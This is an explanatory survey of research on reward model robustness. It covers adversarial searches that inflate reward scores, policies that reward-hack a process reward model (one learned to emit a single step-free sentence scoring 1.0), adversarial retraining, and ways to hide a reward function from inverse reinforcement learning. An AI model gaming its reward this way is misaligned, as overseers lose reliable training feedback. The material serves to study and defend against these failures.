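A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary reward model scores only the whole response. Developers use process reward models to train language models in mathematics. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models in three ways.

They began with edits that were not designed to raise the score. Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering the steps changed the average score by at most 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. Edits that make a solution wrong or irrelevant should lower its score sharply, but the two models in this test did not always respond that way:

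| Edit | Average change, Qwen (7 billion parameters) | Average change, Skywork (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap the question for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably catching swapped questions and Qwen as mostly missing them, which does not match these averages. Among the other edits, each model largely misses at least one that the other penalises more.

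The second test used the models' gradients to search for strings of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings raised the average score from a smaller Skywork model (1.5 billion parameters) from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight flawed solutions that the search had not used. The larger Skywork model's average score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Qwen gives each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score lowered another's.

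The last test used ordinary training rather than a deliberate attempt to mislead the reward model. The researchers trained a small language model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the process reward as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no wrong step. Qwen had completely withstood the deliberate search, so passing one kind of test is poor evidence about the others.

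The researchers reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the policy had learned. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 43 per cent of the gain. The rest probably did not come from sound reasoning either, since almost none of the answers were right.

Rewording had made almost no difference in the first test. The comparison isn't exact, because that test used the larger Skywork model, but it suggests that a reward model can ignore style in ordinary solutions and still depend on it in the solutions that training produces. The experiment shows that scores can rise a lot without better answers, but the policy could solve almost none of these problems before training, so it's unclear whether the same reward would harm a more capable one.

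### Small edits and meaningless text

Rewording a log is a minimal change when change is measured by the number of words altered and the meaning stays the same. Meaningless text can also score highly, but it is not a small change to any sensible answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to produce such text. They substituted tokens in its output according to a fixed mapping before the reward model scored it, and used only the scores as feedback. One of the reward models they targeted, the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy test. They compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

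| Text | Llama version: average score | Llama version: share beating GPT-5 | Qwen version: average score | Qwen version: share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Trained gibberish, first substitution | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Trained gibberish, second substitution | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Random tokens score badly, so the reward models do not overrate everything unfamiliar. The high scores go to rare patterns that only a search is likely to find. In one attack, the first 1,792 tokens of the gibberish scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 scored above 30, so an audit that scored only excerpts would have missed the problem.

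These numbers overstate the danger in ordinary RLHF, because the researchers switched off the KL penalty that normally keeps a policy near its reference. Suppose the reference policy gave each token of the gibberish a probability of one in ten, which is generous. With τ = 0.01, a policy that always produced 2,048 such tokens would incur a penalty of 0.01 × 2,048 × ln 10, or about 47 points, which is more than the 26 points by which the best attack beat GPT-5's answers. At the same rate, the penalty for rewording ten tokens is only 0.23 points. A KL penalty, or a filter for improbable text, can therefore stop gibberish but still let small, fluent edits through, so the reward model itself has to score those edits correctly.

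### Retraining on the model's own failures

Adversarial training looks for a reward model's errors and uses them as training data:

1. Generate outputs that the current reward model may overrate.
2. Decide which of them really are bad.
3. Add the bad ones to the training data as rejected outputs, and retrain.
4. Search again for failures of the new model, and stop when further rounds bring no improvement.

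The second step is the hardest. If unusual but good outputs end up among the rejected examples, the new model learns to penalise them. Having people check every candidate is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement between two reward models. In their controlled experiments, the two models differ only in the random order of their training data. They tend to agree on familiar outputs and to diverge on unfamiliar ones. The method, called Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses y that maximise

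R₁(y) − k R₂(y)

provided that R₁, the score from the model under attack, is above the average for ordinary responses. Scores are in standard deviations and k is around 10. A response that scores +1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 21, while one that scores +3 on both earns −27, so the search avoids responses that both models rate highly. The researchers keep only responses with an exceptionally large disagreement. They pair each with an ordinary response labelled as better, and add about 1,000 pairs to the data before training a new model from scratch.

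Disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. Its correlation with quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the responses from the search. Penalising all disagreement during policy training would therefore mostly add noise.

The search found a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long text containing nonsense, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the high-scoring response was the worse one in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of the pairs they checked. For the model with the 83 per cent figure, a language model judge confirmed only 24 per cent, so an automated judge may share the flaw it is supposed to detect.

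*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) instead trains a generator and a process reward model against each other. The generator rewrites a correct step from a solution. It earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Half of the solution steps it trains on are correct, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that it doesn't forget how to catch old errors.

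An automatic checker identifies which rewritten steps are wrong. It first requires the new step to be between half and twice as long as the original, similar in meaning, and within a normalised edit distance of 0.35. It then compares the algebra, numbers and units with the original. The first set of limits defines "minimal" precisely, but the checker works only where a correct solution already exists, and it could mark a valid alternative derivation as wrong.

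The generator's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated two probabilities correctly but gave them equal weight when averaging them, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

The combined method in Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, needs no judge for most of its examples. It relies on the rule that damaging a text should not raise its score, and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever an edited text outscores its original:

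w × max(0, R(edited) − R(original))²

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The edits are typing errors and misplaced words, token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text. A fourth ingredient shifts the numerical representation of the words slightly in the direction that most increases the training loss. The rule can be wrong, because replacing a word occasionally improves a text.

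### What retraining gained and what it cost

| Method | Reward model | Effect on later policy training | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Policy keeps improving for two to three times as many steps | RewardBench: 83.3% before, 84.0% after |
| Two-player training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, scoring steps | Solver reaches 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% using the best rival process reward model | Solvers choosing steps with its help average 2.3 points more than with that rival |
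| Combined method | Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters; Llama 3.1 with 8 billion for policy training | A language-model judge prefers the new policy in 46% of comparisons and the old one in 40–43% | Average of two benchmarks: 63.3% before, 62.9% after |

None of the methods greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, but some caused small losses that don't show in the averages. Adv-RM raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 61.2 to 64.0 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.2 to 96.1 per cent. In the test where reward models helped solvers choose steps, two-player training scored slightly lower than its rival on MATH500 for three of the four solvers. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points in that test, but a simple average of their published results across solvers and benchmarks gives 2.3.

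In the controlled experiments, Adv-RM improved the best policy only slightly. The main benefit was that training could run longer before the policy began to exploit the reward, which helps an owner who can't tell when to stop. The method took 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples resembled one another.

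The policy in the two-player experiment started at 76.8 per cent on MATH500, so it could already solve most of the problems. Even the rival process reward model, which had no adversarial training, raised its score to 83.0 per cent. The policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained learned almost nothing useful, but this difference may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of the problems as to the reward model.

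Tamber and colleagues also found that policies stayed closer to their starting point with the combined method, which is consistent with less exploitation of the reward. The preference for the new policies was statistically significant but small, and it came from a language model, which could make systematic errors of its own.

### Showing people trajectories that never happened

A search can safely add thousands of bad logs to a training set, but a bad trip can do damage. The owner shouldn't have to let the robot drive through a crowd to find out whether the reward model overrates that behavior.

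Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST that asks people about imagined trajectories. A program first learns a simulator from recorded behaviour. It then composes trajectories that maximise

J(trajectory) + λ log p(trajectory)

J measures how useful a person's answer would be, p is the trajectory's probability under the simulator, and λ sets how realistic the result must be. The program uses four versions of J:

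- The highest predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the model overrates.
- The lowest predicted reward, which checks whether the model recognises danger.
- The greatest disagreement among several reward models.
- The greatest difference from trajectories that people have already labelled.

A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the program retrains the reward models, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the models' output.

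In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one after deployment. Reward models trained only on labels for real trajectories never learned about the danger, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. Programs that always gave the correct label stood in for human users. The test favoured imagined trajectories, because the unsafe states lay where the agent rarely went during training. The simulator also learned from random movements, which could be dangerous in a real environment.

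*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addressed both weaknesses. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off its edge, and the simulator learned from their recordings. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the simulator and drawing a curve of how much reward each moment deserved. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour, and the next 200 showed behaviour that the reward model rated very high or very low.

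The agent's task was to collect apples. Training it caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were the contractors' mistakes. Removing the recordings with falls made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety, so the simulator did not need examples of the accident. However, the human feedback created a new loophole. The contractors rewarded the agent for being close to an apple, so the policy with the highest reward would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers had to add a handwritten bonus for eating apples.

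Learned simulators have since become much more realistic. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes edited video scenes that test how robots respond to hazards. One simulated robot was told to close a laptop and did so even though a pair of scissors was in the way. Another touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The researchers then staged the scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

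In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report a correlation of 0.989 between their simulator's evaluations of robot policies and tests on real robots, but they warn that simulator errors can make individual runs unreliable. A simulator with such a high correlation can rank policies but may still get a rare accident wrong, and a search for the highest predicted reward may find the simulator's mistakes as easily as the reward model's. People should therefore label what they see in a clip, and the owner should check a sample of surprising clips with props or at low speed.

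### When retraining only moves the weakness

Tamber and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of edit protects against others. In rerankers, which sort search results, training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of that attack from 21.1 to 0.2 per cent. But the success rate of token swaps chosen with gradients rose from 97.9 to 100 per cent, and these attacks needed fewer steps. Protection carried over better in reward models, though still unevenly. Training on gradient-guided swaps cut their success rate from 95.3 to 68.3 per cent, but cut that of swaps suggested by a language model only from 99.3 to 97.0 per cent.

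Combining the training methods helped most, but the kind of edit missing from the training mix remained the easiest:

| Attack on the reward model | Success before | Success after combined training | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and misplaced words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
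| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

Each step makes one edit, and a failed search counts as 512 steps. These averages matter as much as the success rates because a rejected answer that needs hundreds of edits to beat a good one is no longer minimally altered, and a reader would probably notice. The swaps from a language model are more worrying because they need fewer edits and leave the text readable.

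When a search stops finding failures, the reward model may still have failures that the search cannot find. Adv-RM's search no longer succeeded after two rounds, but it looks only for responses on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses any response that both overrate. The generator in two-player training rarely produced steps that apply a theorem without checking its conditions, and the finished reward model accepted such steps. Training on the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found might remove those patterns but not others, and they leave that experiment to future work.

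### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who has read about a defence will start with the attacks it doesn't cover, such as outputs that both reward models overrate in Adv-RM, or swaps suggested by a language model in the case of the combined method. The owner's tester should have the same information as the attacker, including the reward model's parameters. The tester should also design a new search for the retrained model, because replaying the examples that defeated the old model mainly shows whether the new one has learned them.

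The tester also needs enough time to search for attacks. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 edits and tried 256 candidates for each. When they reduced the search to 128 edits and 64 candidates in a test on a search model, adversarial training appeared to give much more protection. Their gradient-based attack used the defended model's own parameters, but they didn't redesign their attacks around the defence, so even the larger search may underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

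For the delivery robot, the tester could change up to ten words in the log of a trip by B, without changing its meaning, to try to make it score higher than an honest log of a trip by A. Someone who can't see the scores should check that the meaning hasn't changed. The owner should keep at least one kind of edit out of all retraining, to test whether the reward model has improved in general or only memorised the edits it was trained on.

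The owner should then train a copy of the robot on the new reward in a simulator and record which routes it actually takes. If its logs score higher while it takes route B more often, the reward model still has a weakness that training can exploit, even if the tester couldn't find it.

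## Why random behaviour does not hide a reward function

An owner who has kept a reward function correct may still want to keep it secret. Ordinary good behaviour reveals it, because an observer can infer what the agent is rewarded for by watching it do its job well.

### Who wants secrecy

Much of the research concerns security patrols. Chirra and colleagues describe how police planners may divide a city into regions and base each region's reward on its crime rate and wealth. A burglar who infers those rewards learns which districts the police rank lowest. Similarly, in network defence, an administrator keeps switching a company's network between configurations so that an intruder's knowledge goes out of date. The reward is higher for configurations that are harder to break into, so an intruder who recovers it knows which configuration to wait for.

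*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses IRL to infer the goals of people who attack networks.

A competitor who recovers a well-designed reward function can train its own agent without paying for the design. *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2020) describes a related case in which a corporation's investment decisions reveal what it knows about the market, although the paper's method protects transition probabilities, not rewards. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019) points out that a recommender system's rewards may come from its users' past behaviour, so anyone who recovers the rewards learns about those users.

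### Randomising with a floor on return

The obvious remedy is to act less predictably. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, worked out how to do this at a controlled cost. Their method looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those that earn enough:

maximise −Σ d(s, a) log π(a | s)

subject to Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ floor

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and d is the occupancy measure, so unpredictability counts for more in states that the agent visits often.

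If the delivery robot's floor is an average reward of 0.92 a trip, it takes A on 60 per cent of trips, since 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. This is as often as it can take B without its average falling below the floor, and taking B less often would make it easier to predict.

Paruchuri and colleagues wanted to stop an adversary from guessing the agent's next action. In one of their examples, a team of drones watches over a humanitarian crisis, and someone who can predict the flight paths could attack a food convoy while the drones are elsewhere. They assume the adversary knows the policy. Even so, high entropy helps because the next action remains uncertain. For example, a thief who knows the robot's policy and waits on route A will miss it four days in ten.

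Chirra and colleagues prove that this kind of randomness, which is meant to hide an agent's next action, does not hide its reward function.

### How the reward leaks

The argument has four steps.

1. Replace the floor with a price. Instead of requiring a minimum return, give the agent λ times its return plus its entropy, and choose λ so that the return lands exactly on the floor. This produces the same policy because the entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure and the constraints are linear.
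2. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy follows what researchers call the optimal soft policy. The randomised policy is therefore the optimal soft policy for the reward λr, which is the true reward multiplied by a constant.
3. Maximum causal entropy IRL assumes that it is watching exactly this kind of agent. Given the true occupancy measure, it returns a reward r̃ whose optimal soft policy matches the observed behaviour.
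4. λr and r̃ now have the same optimal soft policy. By an earlier theorem of Skalse and Abate, two such rewards put all policies in the same order. Multiplying by a positive λ doesn't change the order either, so the observer has the full ordering under the true reward.

The floor affects only λ. A lower floor makes λ smaller and the behaviour more random, but the observer still infers the same ordering.

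For the robot with a floor of 0.92, the log-odds of A against B are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is positive, so A is better. With a third route C worth 0.2 and a floor of 0.84, the most random policy takes A, B and C on 53.4, 35.8 and 10.8 per cent of trips. The log-odds are then 0.40 for A against B and 1.60 for A against C, so B's reward lies a quarter of the way down from A's to C's, which matches the actual rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2.

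To behave as randomly as possible for a given loss of return, the agent has to make mistakes that lose little return more often than mistakes that lose a lot. An observer can then infer the rewards from how often the agent makes each mistake.

A less random policy can reveal less. Paruchuri and colleagues also give a faster method that simply mixes the best policy with a uniform one. At the same floor of 0.84, the robot would take A on about 68 per cent of trips and B and C on 16 per cent each. The observer still sees that A is best but can't tell B from C. (They introduced the faster methods because they took the entropy objective to be neither convex nor concave. The version weighted by visits is in fact concave, which the first step of the proof requires.)

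### How much an observer learns from limited data

A real observer sees a finite number of trips. Suppose the observer knows the floor and starts with even odds on which route is better. Each trip by A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each trip by B divides them by 1.5. The odds are 2.25 to 1 after ten trips, six by A and four by B, and about 3,300 to 1 after 100 trips with the same split.

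Lowering the floor to 0.902 reduces the share of trips by A to 51 per cent, and the observer then needs about 10,000 trips to become equally sure. At one trip a day, that takes 27 years. An owner with one slow robot might accept this, but an observer watching 100 robots on the same policy would need 100 days.

Chirra and colleagues also give a formula for how quickly the observer's error shrinks with more demonstrations. It depends on the number of possible policies, which is infinite in their set-up, so their experiments are better evidence. They gave an observer ten demonstrations from an agent using maximum-entropy randomisation in three settings: simulated network defence, a small Frozen Lake grid and randomly generated environments. The observer used IQ-Learn, a form of maximum entropy IRL suited to small samples. A new agent trained on the recovered reward earned almost as much as the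 best possible policy, even when the floor was very low. Ten demonstrations reveal more here than ten trips by the robot, because each one contains many decisions. Like any rollout test, this shows only whether the best policy leaked.

Chirra and colleagues then gave the observer the true occupancy measure and compared the recovered reward with the original:

| Environment | Pearson correlation | EPIC distance |
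|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Network defence | 0.09 | 0.70 |

These figures fit the theorem well in the small environments and badly in the large ones. If the observer had the full ordering every time, the last row might be expected to resemble the first. Part of the gap may come from the measures, since potential shaping changes the correlation and redistribution over next states changes the EPIC distance, although neither affects the ordering. The IRL program may also not have reached the exact solution that the proof assumes. In network defence, the policies that the same researchers designed to mislead the observer leaked more by both measures. The theorem shows that an owner can't rely on entropy to keep a reward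 function secret, but how much a given observer recovers depends on the task.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy, the technique that limited the influence of any one record in a poisoned log, can also disguise the reward function itself. The noise then makes two neighbouring reward functions r and r′ hard to tell apart from the result:

P(result | r) ≤ e^ε P(result | r′) + δ

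A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. If the failure probability δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, an observer who starts with even odds between two neighbours can never become more than 52.5 per cent sure of either.

The guarantee depends on which reward functions count as neighbours. Wang and Hegde count two functions as neighbours if they differ by at most 1 at every point. Their method adds a random curve to the agent's estimates of return as it learns, so that the guarantee holds however many states an observer asks about. In *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) count two functions as neighbours if they differ in a single entry by at most a chosen amount b. They add noise once, to the rewards themselves, and then plan as usual. Anything an observer infers from the agent's behaviour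 is computed from the noisy rewards, so the guarantee covers it too, whatever method the observer uses.

### Why the ordering can survive the noise

In the robot example, with b = 0.2, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula in Benvenuti and colleagues requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on each route's reward. The robot draws this noise once, then takes the route with the higher noisy reward every day. That route is A with a probability of 61 per cent, so the expected reward is 0.92 a trip, the same as with a floor of 0.92. An observer who sees only trips by A can be only about 61 per cent sure that A is better, however long they watch, because the robot never redraws the noise. The drawback for the owner is a 39 per cent chance that the robot takes B every day.

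Multiplying the rewards by ten, to 10 and 8, while keeping b, ε and δ the same changes neither the formal guarantee nor the true ordering of policies. But the gap is now 2 and the noise is still 0.5, so A stays ahead with 99.7 per cent probability, and the robot's route reveals which reward is higher. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only numerically close reward functions, and here all of these rank the policies in the same order.

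An owner could set b to match the gap, but noise hides the better route by sometimes sending the robot down the worse one. Benvenuti and colleagues report an average loss of only 5 per cent at ε = 1.3, in a 4 × 4 grid where two agents have to meet at a goal, with a reward of 5 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Their bound puts the probability that the goal keeps the highest reward at no more than 99.6 per cent at ε = 1 and 63 per cent at ε = 0.1, where the average loss was 108 per cent. (The paper gives b as 2, but these probabilities match b = 1.) When they raised the goal's reward to 50, the loss at ε = 0.1 fell to 1.5 per cent, and the bound rose to 99.7 per cent. They take this as a sign that privacy and performance are compatible. The result is discouraging for an owner who wants to hide the location of the goal, because the loss was small where the goal was likely to keep the highest reward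 despite the noise.

Noise can still delay an observer who sees only one run. In another of their simulations, a high-speed vehicle flew towards a target through waypoints chosen with noisy rewards, while an adversary extrapolated its path. Without noise, the adversary identified the target when the vehicle was 101.5 km away. With ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the adversary identified the target. That adversary did not use IRL and had no earlier flights to learn from.

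### Testing private agents with IRL

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested the protection directly. They trained agents with eight differentially private algorithms on 24 Frozen Lake maps, using nine settings of ε from 0.1 to infinity (no noise). They then ran IRL as an observer who knew the map and the finished policy, and measured the distance between the recovered reward and the true one.

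The distance did not depend on ε. In one algorithm, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.21 to 2,080 between the weakest and strongest settings, and the observer did no worse. Results without noise were similar. The learning algorithm mattered more than the privacy setting. Agents trained with deep Q-networks revealed the least about their reward functions and those trained with value iteration revealed the most, although they earned similar returns.

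Prakash and colleagues conclude that a private policy does not mean a private reward. Their experiment shows that changing ε did not control how well the reward was hidden. It is weaker evidence that the observer learned much, because a poor attack would also give similar results at every ε, and their IRL method was the simplest available. They compared rewards by normalised numerical distance and by counting changes of sign, neither of which shows whether the ordering of the rewards leaked. They also fixed the random seed, which may be why the recovered rewards hardly varied between repeated runs.

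Chirra and colleagues cite this result against differential privacy, but their own figures are more favourable to it. When they tested Wang and Hegde's algorithm against an observer with the true occupancy measure, the correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.31 in random environments, 0.11 in Frozen Lake and 0.09 in Four Rooms. These correlations are far below those for maximum-entropy randomisation in environments of the same kind, and close to those for their own best method. Their stronger objection is that the return varied widely between runs with the same amount of noise, and nothing in the algorithm guarantees a minimum return.

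### A guarantee built for a different threat

A defender of differential privacy can reply that critics are testing it on the wrong task. It was originally designed to let people publish an analysis of a dataset without revealing whether any one person was in it. Lei and colleagues describe the attacker it guards against as someone who knows every record but one. Some private learning algorithms serve that original purpose by treating each training episode as a different person's data, so Prakash and colleagues left them out of their tests.

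Suppose the robot's owner learned its reward from 100 customers. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, changing one customer's answer can raise the probability of any policy by at most about 11 per cent. Someone who watches the robot, or even steals its software, learns almost nothing about that customer's answer. This is the right protection for an owner who promised the customers confidentiality, but the robot may still take A every day, which would show the whole town that customers prefer A.

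The reply does not work for every paper. Wang and Hegde say explicitly that their method protects rewards from IRL, and Benvenuti and colleagues aim to limit whatever an observer might infer.

A more direct approach defines the neighbours by the secret itself. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) trains an agent on pairs of simulated worlds that differ in one private fact, and penalises it for any behaviour that would help an unauthorised observer tell which world the agent is in. For the robot, route A would be better in one world and route B in the other. If the observer can watch for years, the robot has to behave almost identically in both worlds, so it can hardly use its knowledge of which route is better.

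### The uniform exception

The leak theorem applies only if the floor is above the return of the uniform policy, which picks every available action equally often. If the floor is at or below that return, the most random policy is the uniform one and λ is zero. IRL then produces a reward under which all policies are equally good, so the observer learns nothing.

For the robot with two routes, that means a floor of 0.90 and an even split between the routes. The robot then loses 0.10 of return per trip, compared with 0.08 at the floor of 0.92. The loss grows quickly when some of the options are bad. Adding route C lowers the return from uniform random choice to 0.67. In the version of Frozen Lake that Chirra and colleagues used, an agent that falls into a hole is trapped and loses 1 at every remaining step, so choosing directions at random would drastically reduce its return.

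Paruchuri and colleagues let the owner require randomness only in the states where an adversary could exploit predictability. The owner can similarly limit randomness to some of the actions. If the robot splits its trips evenly between A and B and never takes C, it loses 0.10 a trip instead of 0.33 and still hides which of A and B is better, but an observer can see that C is the worst.

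## Misleading an observer without causing a catastrophe

Splitting trips evenly between A and B hides which route is better. An owner can also try to make the observer believe that B is better by sending the robot along B more often than A. In a task with hazards, the robot must mislead the observer without driving into one.

Chen and colleagues designed a defence around both requirements. They note that slightly different reward functions can produce agents of very different quality, so a good one is worth hiding. The trajectories the owner pollutes must still look like an expert's.

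### Choosing where to disturb a trajectory

To measure how badly IRL has done, the method combines expected value difference (the return lost by acting on the inferred reward) with mean reward loss (the average error in the rewards themselves). Each detects errors that the other misses. If IRL swaps the rewards for B and C, inferring (1.0, 0.2, 0.8) instead of (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), the expected value difference is 0 but the average error is 0.4. If it infers (0.98, 1.0, 0) instead of (1.0, 0.98, 0), the average error is only 0.013, but the robot takes the wrong route.

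Chen and colleagues combine the two measures by clustering rewards. Their clustering algorithm, agglomerative nesting (AGNES), starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Given rewards of 1.0, 0.98 and 0.2, it would first merge 1.0 and 0.98, leaving a good group and a bad one. Such groups help judge a leak because an observer who sorts the states correctly has learned most of what matters, even if their estimates of the exact values are wrong.

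The clustering also helps pick the states where the method starts to perturb the reward. Choosing these states carefully can keep the change small. For example, a robot that behaves normally for most of a trip and then leaves its usual route after one junction alters less of the trajectory than one that behaves oddly throughout. A separate model, called intrinsic fear, helps keep the polluted trajectories safe by predicting the probability of an imminent catastrophe.

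Chen and colleagues tested the method against seven IRL algorithms on Object World, a grid scattered with coloured objects in which a square's reward depends on which colours are nearby. They report that the polluted trajectories made IRL perform worse while staying minimal and non-catastrophic. Using seven algorithms is a broad test of whether the method depends on one way of inferring rewards, but a single simulated grid is a much narrower test of safety, because far less can go wrong there than on a street.

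### Predicting a catastrophe before it happens

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, developed the fear model to stop deep Q-learning agents from forgetting accidents they had learned to avoid, a problem unrelated to secrecy. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimated returns with a neural network and trains it on stored experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid an accident, examples of it become rare in that store. The network then forgets the accident, and the agent gradually returns to the behaviour that causes it. A self-driving car trained this way might hit a few pedestrians from time to time, because it would need new examples of such accidents to keep avoiding them.

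Their remedy is a second network, F, with its own memory. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The number of states it labels as dangerous is the fear radius. F trains on equal numbers of both kinds and gives each state a score from 0 to 1. The agent's learning target then includes a penalty:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

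Here s′ is the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The paper leaves γ out of this formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.)

Suppose the robot can follow a canal path for a reward of 1.0 or a main road for 0.8. The best future return is 5 either way, γ is 0.9 and λ is 2. The fear score is 0.3 on the canal path and 0.01 on the main road.

| | Canal path | Main road |
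|---|---|---|
| Target without fear | 1.0 + 4.5 = 5.50 | 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.30 |
| Fear penalty | 2 × 0.3 = 0.60 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Target with fear | 4.90 | 5.28 |

The penalty makes the robot choose the road, but it would still choose the canal if the fear factor were below about 0.69. The method therefore discourages danger without forbidding it.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy is rarely in a dangerous state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a dangerous state with probability at most ε, the penalised agent's average reward is at most λε below the best possible. With λ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. With λ = 40, which the researchers used in one experiment, the limit rises to 0.4, which is a much weaker guarantee.

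That experiment used Adventure Seeker, a simulated hill where a player earns more the higher it climbs but falls off if it goes too far. Ordinary agents kept falling as long as they kept learning, while every agent with a fear model stopped within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a fear model that gave only five steps' warning sometimes failed because the agent could no longer recover. The researchers used a radius of 20 steps for Cart-Pole.

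Results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the fear model raised the score and reduced the number of lost lives, which Lipton and colleagues counted as catastrophes. In Seaquest, it raised the score but left the catastrophe rate about the same. The researchers suggest that the agent may have accepted catastrophes in exchange for more reward, which any finite penalty allows.

Using intrinsic fear to guard against deception has further problems. The model learns from catastrophes that have already happened, so the owner needs accident records or a simulator in which accidents do no harm. Half of the model's training examples are also dangerous, so its score overstates the probability of danger when dangerous states are less common in practice. If one state in 100 is dangerous, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 1 per cent. An owner who wants to reject trips above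 a given risk therefore has to recalibrate the score first.

Deception also takes the agent to unusual places, where the fear model has had little training. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the loss from an imperfect fear model gains an extra term when how often the agent visits each state changes between updates. It would be sensible to retrain the fear model on simulated trips by the deceptive policy before using that policy on the road.

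Caution can reveal part of the reward function. If a robot always keeps well clear of the canal, an observer can infer that the canal carries a large negative reward, even if the observer is completely wrong about A and B.

### Rewarding the wrong behaviour, up to a limit

Max Misinformation, the algorithm that Chirra and colleagues propose, gives the agent a second reward function, the anti-reward r⁻, which is high for behaviour that a good agent would avoid. The agent maximises the anti-reward but has to keep its true return above a floor:

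maximise Σ d(s, a) r⁻(s, a)

subject to Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ floor

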